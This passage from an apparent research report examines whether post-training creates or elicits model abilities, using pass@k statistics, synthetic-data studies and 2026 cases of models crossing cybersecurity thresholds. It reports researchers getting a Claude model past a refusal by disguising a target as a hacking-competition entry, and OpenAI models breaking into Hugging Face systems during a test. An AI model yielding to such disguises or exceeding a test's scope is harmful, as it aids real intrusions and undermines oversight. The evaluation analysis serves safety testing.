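| 2 | 15.4% | 38.9 | 42.87 |

Qwen scored 36.6 before any of this training. The original tasks added about 4 points, and two rounds of hardening added another 2.3, nearly all in the first round. That is a modest effect, and the team reports only one random sample of solutions per stage, so the difference between the scores after the first and second rounds may be noise. With 1,500 solutions instead of 500, Qwen reached 45.0.

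The model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions, so mixed groups played no part in its gain. It probably improved because solutions to the harder tasks are longer and show more planning, checking and recovery from mistakes. In the transcripts the team examined, the fine-tuned model was better at coordinating steps that depend on each other and at using error messages to repair its work. It still scored well below its teacher, which averaged 54.4 on the same benchmarks.

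### Gains at difficulties never trained on

If a model improved only on tasks as hard as those it trained on, a developer could predict the effect of a new batch of training data fairly well. Kabra and colleagues tested whether improvement is limited in this way, using questions generated by fixed rules without a language model. One generator creates small worlds of 25 people and produces questions about their relationships, such as who is the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching. The model receives an article on each person and has to follow the relationships from one article to the next. Training questions required between one and nine of these "hops". Another generator produces arithmetic problems with 2 to 20 operations.

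The researchers used reinforcement learning to train several small models on 10,000 questions from one generator at a time, then tested them on new worlds and new problems. Scores rose at every level of difficulty, including levels harder than any in training. Because the people and facts were fictional and new, the models could not have succeeded by remembering answers.

Such a gain can arise because long tasks chain many steps together, so a small improvement in a basic step, hardly visible on short tasks, can produce a large jump on long ones. The idealised model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes half of its 34-step tasks. If training raises its success rate on those tasks to 90%, its reliability on each step must have risen to about 99.7%. Its success rate on 100-step tasks then rises from 13% to 73%, even though it was never trained on any.

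The training also improved results on five benchmarks of real-world questions, most of them drawn from Wikipedia, but the improvement depended on the training method. Kabra and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on the arithmetic problems with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same kind of problem. They tested both methods on real-world questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two Wikipedia passages.

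| Model and training | Accuracy on synthetic arithmetic | Score on HotpotQA (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, before | 2.4% | 0.36 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 77.4% | 0.40 |
| After reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before | 13.5% | 0.59 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 77.4% | 0.58 |
| After reinforcement learning | 85.3% | 0.67 |

With supervised fine-tuning, the smaller model became much better at the arithmetic problems than its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning, but it improved far less on real questions. A score on tasks like those in the training set can therefore greatly overstate how much a model has improved on other tasks.

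Part of the improvement on real questions may also come from learning to format answers correctly. In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded models only for putting answers in the right format. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's HotpotQA score from 0.59 to 0.64, which is most of the gain in the table. It made little difference for Qwen3-0.6B, so that model's improvement is better evidence of greater skill. Format training alone raised an older model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from 0.02 to 0.43, a gain that could be mistaken for better reasoning.

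The benefit was less consistent for the two largest models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. They were stronger to begin with, and the researchers had to cut the number of attempts per question from 16 to 8 and 4 because memory was limited. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of including both right and wrong answers, but a group of 4 has only a 34% chance. The larger models may therefore have had much less to learn from, and it remains unclear from this experiment whether such simple data would help a frontier model. Training on real questions of the same kind as the test also worked better than training on fictional ones.

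### When a model writes its own training data

Synthetic data does not always help, especially if a model writes its own questions without guidance. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this with five small models in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*. Each model began with human-written examples and added its own questions over five rounds. A stronger model checked the answers, and the researchers retrained from the same starting point each time. The scores for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct are averages over four reasoning benchmarks.

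| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.10 |
| Human examples only | 71.92 |
| Human examples plus questions imitating a few samples | 71.20 |
| Human examples plus questions from Self-Instruct, a standard method | 71.45 |
| Human examples plus questions from the researchers' method, KITE | 72.86 |

With either of the two simpler methods, adding the extra questions made the model perform worse than training on the human examples alone. The averages can also hide gains in some skills and losses in others. When the researchers estimated Llama-3-8B-Instruct's separate skills in school mathematics, they found that training on synthetic data had improved some strong skills, such as solving problems about money, and worsened weak ones, such as algebra. A language model assigned the skill labels and no expert checked them, so the individual estimates are rough. The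 pattern is plausible, though, because a model that writes freely tends to produce more of what it already knows.

KITE counters this tendency by prompting for questions about the model's weak skills. It then samples several answers to each question and keeps the questions on which the plausible answers disagree moderately. Complete agreement usually means the question is too easy or the model is confidently wrong, while extreme disagreement suggests the question is too hard for the model. This is much the same principle as keeping mixed groups, applied to supervised fine-tuning.

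For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the full method raised the average score from 43.5 to 45.2. Shifting the selection towards more or less certain questions lowered the average by about half a point. Leaving out the search for weak skills lowered it by 2 points, eliminating the entire gain. In this experiment, choosing the right skills mattered more than precisely adjusting question difficulty.

### Filling a gap in the data

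A similar result holds for agents that use tools. Yang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that a valid, solvable task teaches an agent little if it already handles that kind of task. Their system, EvoSyn, examines an agent's failures after each round of training and changes the topics of the next tasks accordingly. For instance, an agent that fails at refunds may be struggling to calculate amounts or to follow the order of steps that company policy requires, and more ordinary refund tasks would not fix that. With tasks aimed at such weaknesses, an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 70.9% average success after the first round to 77.8% at the end, 13.3 points above the best competing task-generation method.

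AI agents can also run the whole search for better data. When they control all of post-training, as in the benchmark PostTrainBench, they spend most of their effort revising the training examples. *AutoSFT* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents built for this search. In each round, the agents study the model's mistakes, choose or write new examples, and retrain Qwen3-1.7B-Base from its original weights. The training program and the limit on the amount of data stay the same, so apart from random variation, differences in results between rounds come from the data.

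The tests, IFEval and IFBench, consist of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. One skill was repeating the user's request word for word before answering. For eight rounds the model did this about 40% of the time. In round 9 the agents added newly written examples for it, and the success rate rose to 75.6%, then stayed between 62% and 80%. Over the whole run, the ability to write new examples raised the best overall IFEval score only from 78.15 to 81.58. An average score can therefore change little while the success rate on one skill nearly doubles, which matters if that skill is dangerous.

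The new examples filled gaps in the existing data and were not especially hard. Each combination of requirements that the agents targeted in round 9 had between 4 and 161 matching examples, and the agents considered 1,000 sufficient. Adding more of the same examples would not have worked. In a separate comparison, a run that varied the wording and position of the request to repeat improved strict accuracy by 34.8 points, while a run that only added examples built on the same template improved it by 1.2 points.

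New data also failed completely for one constraint, on odd and even numbers of syllables. The agents wrote three batches of examples, and the model scored zero every time. He et al. suggest that more examples can't teach a constraint that the model is not yet able to follow. A missing skill therefore may not appear as soon as someone writes data for it, but a tester still can't assume that a skill stuck at 40% for eight rounds will stay there.

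The process is cheap. According to an estimate by He and colleagues, 20 rounds take about 130 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips and $1,900 in fees for the models that run the agents and write the examples. However, the model is very small, and a frontier model would cost far more to retrain.

Gains like these can be misleading if test questions leak into the training data, because a model may score higher just from having seen the answers. AutoSFT rejects generated examples that share runs of words with the test sets, but this kind of check can miss paraphrased questions. Even without a leak, the agents see which test items the model fails and write data for those weaknesses, so the score may rise faster than the underlying ability. He and colleagues acknowledge this risk of inflated scores. Fictional worlds, like those of Kabra and colleagues, offer better protection because a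 program can generate fresh ones for testing after training.

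## Does post-training create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

If post-training only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, evaluators could give the base model thousands of attempts at each dangerous task and assume that later training would not unlock anything it never managed. If post-training can also create abilities, the base model's failures don't rule out later success. Researchers have debated this since early 2025, mostly in relation to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their evidence comes from mathematics, programming, puzzles and search, so applying it to dangerous abilities takes some extrapolation.

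### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. A large *k* shows whether a model can solve the task at all, even if it rarely does.

Making exactly *k* attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore make a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the successes, *c*, and use a formula that Mark Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for testing models that write code:

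pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. If a model solves a task in 2 of 10 attempts, there are 120 ways to choose 3 attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%, while pass@1 is 20%. A benchmark score is the average pass@k over all tasks.

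Two models with the same pass@1 can score very differently when given more attempts. A model that always solves 3 out of 10 tasks and never solves the other 7 stays at 30% no matter how many attempts it gets, while a model with a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt has a pass@10 of 97%.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce any answer, and no ability would strictly be new. They therefore suggest looking at the set of outputs a model can practically produce within a limited budget, which they call its "accessible support". Post-training brings out an ability if it makes something within that set more frequent, and creates one if it changes the set. Whether an ability counts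 as new then depends on the budget. A skill that appears once in 5,000 attempts before post-training looks new to a tester who makes 100 attempts, but not to one who makes 50,000.

### Base models that catch up

The main evidence that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They compared base models with their reinforcement-learning-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark of undergraduate science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts each. In a separate training run, the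 success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

The team also checked whether the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. They had the trained model write 16 solutions to each of two competition problems, then calculated how likely the base model was to produce them. These solutions were about as likely as the base model's own more typical ones. Two problems is a very small sample, but the result fits the idea that training shifts probability towards good answers the model could already give.

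Such a shift can still be very large. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) works out an idealised case in which training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant factor. If that factor is 9,000, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will succeed about 90% of the time after training, but a model with no chance of success will stay at zero. Pass@k can never fall in this case, so the losses that Yue and colleagues observed must come from something it leaves out. One possible cause is that real training adjusts a single set of weights for all questions at once, so improving the model's answers to one question can make its answers to another worse.

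One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can get answers right by luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

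Benchmark contamination could also make the base model look more capable than it is. If a problem and its solution were in the pre-training data, the model may recall the solution after a few tries. The post-trained model's lead was especially clear on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the base model's training data ended.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem of lucky guesses and checked some of the reasoning by hand. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems that the base model solved, and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. These samples are small, but Wen and colleagues used a fairly small language model as their judge, and it could make mistakes even though it assessed each solution several times. The original models also caught up in programming, and this result is harder to dismiss because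 a program rarely passes all its tests by luck. Lucky guesses probably explain only part of the pattern in mathematics.

The more recent *What Broke & Why* (2026) also supports the view that post-training brings out existing abilities, but its evidence is much weaker than its wording suggests. It reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and calls this "decisive". On a 30-question test, the drop in pass@64 would be one question.

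### Large gains from a thousand examples

If a model improves greatly after seeing very few examples, it probably had most of the ability already. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning written by a Google Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers also used "budget forcing", which makes the model think for longer by replacing its signal to stop with the word "Wait".

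The team graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions as correct. The model can hardly have learned much new mathematics from examples that were wrong almost half the time. More likely, it learned to work through a problem at length and check its steps. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues that s1 appears to improve with longer thinking mainly because its thinking is cut short at the lower settings. That criticism doesn't apply to the rise from 26.7% to 50.0%, which involved no budget forcing.

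*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used even fewer examples, 817, and raised the same model's score on the same competition from 16.5% to 57.1%. The two teams' starting scores differ by 10 points because the test has only 30 problems and the teams sampled answers differently, so small differences between the two methods' results mean little.

LIMO also fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design whose pre-training data was weaker in mathematics and code, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0%. This is better evidence than the headline gain that post-training brings out existing abilities, because the examples were the same and the main difference was what each model had learned before.

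Neither experiment proves that the ability was already there, because the example solutions came partly or wholly from stronger models, and a model can learn new methods from such solutions. This kind of training, called *distillation*, was the exception in the study by Yue and colleagues, where a model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. But distillation on a much larger set of examples may teach more than 817 or 1,000 examples can.

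In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published on Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert extends the argument to post-training as a whole. Under his "elicitation" interpretation, developers use post-training to extract and amplify valuable behaviour from the base model. He compares this to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains a lot of speed by improving everything around them. For example, he and his colleagues raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct, an open model, from 35 to 48 by improving its post-training while leaving most of its pre-training unchanged.

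The OLMoE example shows that post-training matters, but we would expect the same result if post-training had taught the model new skills. Lambert makes a better argument in reply to people who think post-training does teach new skills. They cite datasets of millions of worked mathematics problems, on which scores keep rising as training continues. He replies that most of the gain comes early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can achieve more than supervised training on millions. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but he thinks it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pre-training.

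### Tasks the starting model never solved

*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) argues that reinforcement learning can expand what a model is able to do if it continues for long enough. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) says *ProRL*'s evidence was strongest on puzzles where the starting model did poorly. That model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not strictly a base model.

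Wu and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the ProRL paper, later tested the ProRL models with at least 1,024 attempts per question. Of 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since a model that rarely solves a question may solve it in one set of attempts and not in another. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version kept its lead over the starting model even at the largest number of attempts.

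On most of the other puzzles the starting model eventually caught up, sometimes only after thousands of attempts. These are the results for a set of puzzles about dice:

| Attempts per question | Solved by the starting model | Solved after ProRL training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% |
| 32 | 10% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 48% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 86% | 100% |
| 8,192 | 100% | 100% |

Wu and colleagues count this as preserving an existing ability because the starting model eventually solved every question. But an evaluator who stopped at 32 attempts would have seen the model go from solving a tenth of the questions to solving all of them. Even after 1,024 attempts with the starting model, the evaluator would have missed about half of what the trained model could do.

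Sun and colleagues offer a clearer case of a new ability. They turned an old computer game, in which players build factories that sort robots, into programming puzzles in a language they had invented, so no model could have seen the language in pre-training. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. Those 12,800 failures imply, with 95% confidence, an average success rate below about 1 in 4,300.

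Training with a pass-or-fail reward failed because the model had no successes to learn from. The researchers therefore started by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed. The model still completed fewer than 1% of the puzzles, but its attempts were close enough that one occasionally succeeded in full. The researchers then switched to pass-or-fail rewards. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%, including on the test puzzles.

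The long flat stretch may be the most worrying part for safety testing, because a tester who examined a checkpoint 400 steps into that phase would have found almost no ability, even though the jump was close. The result comes from a narrow set of puzzles, although similar jumps occurred with other models and subjects. In separate tests on simulating bouncing balls, models trained this way did well on harder versions and new combinations but still struggled when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

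In one experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), feedback on partial progress also taught a small model behaviour that success-or-failure rewards had not. The model had to produce a particular movie quote, and the reward measured how close its text was to the target. The developer must already have the answer to use such a reward, so the experiment shows what detailed feedback can do but is weaker evidence about whether a model could discover a solution that nobody knows.

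Some models fall between these extremes because they have every skill a task needs but cannot combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve separate algebra problems and then practised chains of three to five through reinforcement learning. It improved a lot if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two problems, and not at all otherwise. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning strengthened individual mathematical skills, but that models often failed to combine them and scored near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills without such examples, a conflict that *Select and Improve* acknowledges. If the examples matter, a minor change to the fine-tuning data could determine whether the next stage of training produces a large gain or none.

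### Agents and long tasks

The 2025 studies mostly had models answer each question in a single response. An agent takes many steps, and the result of each step affects what it can do next. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that training on multi-step tasks might give a model abilities that its base model lacks.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They gave each model 64 attempts per question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

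| Type of question (100 of each) | Newly solved after reinforcement learning | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches in sequence | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but the numbers are too small to be sure. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The mathematics row gives an idea of the noise, since three questions changed in each direction even though the training included no mathematics.

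The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing. After training on the same 200 problems, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 9 questions requiring sequential searches that the fine-tuned agent never solved, while the fine-tuned agent solved only 1 that the other never did. But Wu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in mathematics, where supervised fine-tuning kept or increased the number of questions a model could solve on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. A tester therefore can't tell from the training method alone whether to expect new abilities. Li and Liu argue that this depends more on where the examples or attempts come from and what information they add.

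*KARL* (2026) also reports gains for an agent that searches for information, however many attempts it gets at each question. After training, the agent solved some questions that the original model had failed 16 times out of 16. The paper calls this direct evidence of new capability, which is too strong, because a model with a 10% chance of success would still fail 16 times in a row about 19% of the time. The questions also came from the training data.

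*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation so far. On four kinds of interactive task, the trained agents stayed ahead of the original models as the number of attempts grew, but their individual steps were mostly no better. When the researchers put both versions of a 4-billion-parameter model in the same situation, the trained one chose the better next step in 46.8% of programming cases and 42.8% of cases in a simple navigation game.

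The trained model was much better than the original at recovering from mistakes. When researchers inserted a wrong move, it chose the better next step about two-thirds of the time. It went on to complete 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original, and 51.3% of the games, compared with 38.6%.

Zhu and colleagues then measured how likely the original model would have been to do what the trained one did. The original model was only slightly less likely to take the trained model's individual actions than its own. But it was vastly less likely than the trained model to produce a complete successful run. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, because the second also counts the agent's written reasoning, but both can be true because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If a task depends on 30 choices and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it gets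 all 30 right about once in 44,000 runs. It would probably fail 1,000 attempts in a row, even though it can do every step.

This partly reconciles the two sides. A base model may be able to do every part of a long task but still be unable, in practice, to complete the whole task. Training can then enable it to complete the task without teaching it any new part. A tester who measured only complete successes would call that a new ability.

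### How much a test of the base model can bound

A success is more informative than a failure. If a base model completes a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts, further training may make it do so reliably. The tester should therefore treat the ability as within reach, even if a weaker safety test with only one or two attempts per task has already ruled it out.

If every attempt fails, the tester can say only that the success rate is probably below some level. After *n* independent failures, Wu and colleagues put that level at 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95% confidence, or roughly 3/*n*.

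| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

None of these rates is clearly low enough to be safe. On the dice puzzles, training brought out solutions that the starting model reached less than once in 1,000 attempts. A tester would need to know the lowest success rate that later training could still build on, which depends on how many attempts the developer makes in training and whether the developer rewards partial progress.

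Making thousands of attempts is also practical only for some tasks. It works best when success is hard to reach by luck and a program can check it, as with breaking into a test computer. It would be nearly useless on a virology question that asks which of four statements are true, because there are only 16 possible answers and 100 random guesses would almost always include the right one. For a long laboratory plan, experts would have to read every attempt. For agents, the limit on steps also matters. Zhu and colleagues found that the trained model's advantage shrank or even reversed when they allowed only a few steps.

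Even a very thorough test covers only training that works with what the model can already produce. It provides little evidence about the effects of training on solutions from a stronger teacher model, or on new examples that show the model how to combine its skills. A developer can compare its own training plans with the test conditions, but nobody knows what training will follow once a model's weights can be downloaded. Testers can learn more by fine-tuning the model themselves. Until they do, a score of zero from the base model is best reported with the number of attempts behind it.

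## Have models passed danger thresholds that earlier tests did not foresee?

A model that never completes a long task may already be able to do most of the steps, so a small improvement can suddenly let it succeed. Several models made abrupt gains in 2026, mostly in hacking. In the most serious case, OpenAI found within a few days that a model still in development might have reached its highest cybersecurity threshold. It is much harder to establish whether a post-training change caused any of these gains.

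### How a modest gain can look like a jump

Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If training raises its reliability on each step to 97%, it completes the task about 54% of the time.

| Reliability per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
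| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 97% | 86% | 54% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

A test of single steps would show a gain of only 7 points and might look nearly saturated, while a test of the whole task would show a gain of 42 points. If a developer had set its threshold at completing half of such tasks, the model would go from far below that threshold to just above it. The average number of mistakes over 20 steps would fall from 2 to 0.6.

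Recovering from mistakes has the same effect. If a model gets 10% of steps wrong but notices and repairs half of those errors, it ends up with 95% of steps right and completes 36% of the tasks. Zhu and colleagues also found that the clearest benefit of reinforcement learning for agents was in recovery. A tester who checks only whether a model chooses the right next step would miss this gain.

The steps of a real task are rarely equally hard, though. Often a model can do every step except one, so it fails the task nearly every time. Once it learns that step, its success rate may jump even though nothing else has improved.

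Writing an *exploit*, a program that uses a software flaw to take control of a computer, requires a chain of steps. ExploitBench, one of the tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, scores 16 achievements separately. They range from reaching the flawed code, through crashing the program and reading its memory, to running the attacker's commands. A model that manages ten of them earns partial credit, so testers can see progress that they would miss if they counted only finished exploits.

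### The exploit that Opus 4.8 could not finish

*Hacking OpenAI* (2026), by the security company Hacktron, describes how two successive Claude models worked on the same exploit. The researchers were looking for a way into OpenAI's community forum, which passed some uploaded images to libheif, a widely used image library. Claude Opus 4.8 found that the installed version lacked certain security fixes.

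On July 24, 2026, the researchers used Opus 4.8 to write an exploit that worked as long as address space layout randomisation was turned off. This protection puts a program's contents in unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker also has to find them. With the protection on, Opus 4.8 failed in several separate sessions.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening. In a new session, it produced a working exploit for a Mac within three hours, then adapted it to the kind of server that the forum software used. By 6 a.m. the researchers had confirmed that it worked on a local copy. They left the model running against their own hosted copy, and when they checked at 10 a.m. it had broken in. The researchers then used the exploit on OpenAI's forum and gained access to employees' ChatGPT accounts through a second flaw. They reported the flaws to OpenAI, which paid them a bounty.

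The comparison was not controlled. Hacktron doesn't report how many sessions Opus 4.8 had, and a model with a one-in-five chance of success per session would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The researchers also already knew a lot about the flaw by the time Opus 5 arrived, and they stress that skilled human guidance remained important.

The models' willingness to help may have mattered too. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers used a "special version" of Claude for qualified security practitioners. Even so, Opus refused to write an exploit for a remote system until they made their forum look like a target in a hacking competition. But Hacktron says Opus 4.8 struggled with the exploit rather than refusing to write it, so a difference in ability is the more likely explanation.

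Opus 4.8 did write working exploits in a separate test. Anthropic had models try to turn crashes they had found into exploits, with three trials per crash. An exploit counted only if it read a secret from a file outside the program's *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and failed on the repaired version of the program. Opus 4.8 produced two, and Mythos Preview, another Claude model, produced eight. This comparison is rough because the models were working on different flaws. But the results do show that a model's failure on one exploit is weak evidence that it will fail on another.

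### Hacking skill from general training

Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and it had said the same of Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its hacking skills. They attribute those skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

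Such *transfer*, in which training on one kind of task improves performance on another, is plausible here. Repairing a flaw and exploiting one both require understanding how a program behaves when given input its author did not expect. Both also require running experiments, reading error messages and continuing when an idea fails. The gain would look larger on tasks that chain these skills together.

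In a comparison using flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced them 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more cases.

In another test, the models tried to crash open-source software from roughly 7,000 entry points. Each crash was graded on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program's execution.

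| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Level 3 | 1 | A handful at levels 3 and 4 combined |
| Level 5 | 0 | 10 |

Minor crashes roughly doubled, while complete takeovers went from none to ten. We would expect this pattern if the later levels depend on getting many earlier steps right, but also if the model had learned one or two specific techniques that Opus 4.6 lacked.

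In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren (2026) agrees that the model probably brought dramatic improvements but, unlike Anthropic, suspects that explicit reinforcement learning was the main reason. Beren is an outsider, whereas Carlini and colleagues work at Anthropic. Their denial still leaves some room for doubt, because general coding practice can include a lot of work on memory errors and debugging without anyone labelling it as training in hacking.

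Part of the gain may also come from pre-training a larger model. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Mythos is larger than Opus, so he expected it to score above the previous trend. Outsiders can't separate the effects of pre-training and post-training without scores for the same base model under different post-training.

The improvement itself is less in doubt. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently and found a step up from earlier models, in a field where performance was already rising rapidly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of cyber benchmarks. That argument is weaker for exploits, because Anthropic says no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to capture the model's ability when Mythos Preview was released. The model did better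 than every other model evaluated on two harder exploit benchmarks that appeared soon afterwards, and on an updated version of Anthropic's own test of financial software.

Anthropic initially gave the model only to a limited group of partners. Carlini and colleagues say the reason was the danger that attackers would get such abilities before defenders were ready, and they do not mention a formal cyber threshold. They also say that the abilities emerged very quickly. In March, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was accurate, but readers could not have predicted from it what the next model would do a month later.

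### Astra

OpenAI has a formal threshold for hacking, which makes it easier to tell whether a model crossed it. OpenAI released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, was also rated High.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that tests of Astra "over the past few days" had shown significant advances in cybersecurity and agentic programming. The night before, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A model can reach that level by exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

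OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. On September 1, after further tests, it announced that it now believed Astra did. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

That perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a flaw counts as fully exploited if any of five attempts succeeds, and OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, using far less text, and found two previously unknown flaws.

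Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found new flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it gained full administrator rights starting from an ordinary user's account. These results are much closer to what the threshold describes than a benchmark score is.

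Two of the tests OpenAI had used to identify High capability were saturated by the time of Astra's release, so they could not show how close the model was to Critical, and OpenAI retired them. OpenAI had harder tests, including ExploitBench, but it published no forecast that Astra would reach Critical.

In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI outlined the safeguards it was preparing. With Astra, by contrast, it had to pause work already under way that did not meet its own security requirements for such a model. This suggests that the result came sooner than the company had planned for, though OpenAI had defined the Critical level in 2023 and never says it was surprised.

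On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never paused parts of its development over safety concerns before.

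Astra's scores were only one of OpenAI's two reasons for slowing down, so the pause doesn't show how alarming they were. The other reason was an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. The September statement says the pause followed that incident and gave OpenAI time to secure its training systems. The company restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, on August 28.

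OpenAI does not attribute Astra's jump to post-training data in any of its statements. Astra was a new model that OpenAI tested during development, not a released model that changed after passing its tests. The system card describes its training only in general terms, as varied data followed by reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. OpenAI is more specific about why Astra became safer, crediting changes that range from the mix of pre-training data to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning. If pre-training changed as well, comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol can't isolate the effect of post-training.

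The gain was also uneven. While Astra moved up a level in cybersecurity, it made little progress on several tests of advanced biology.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
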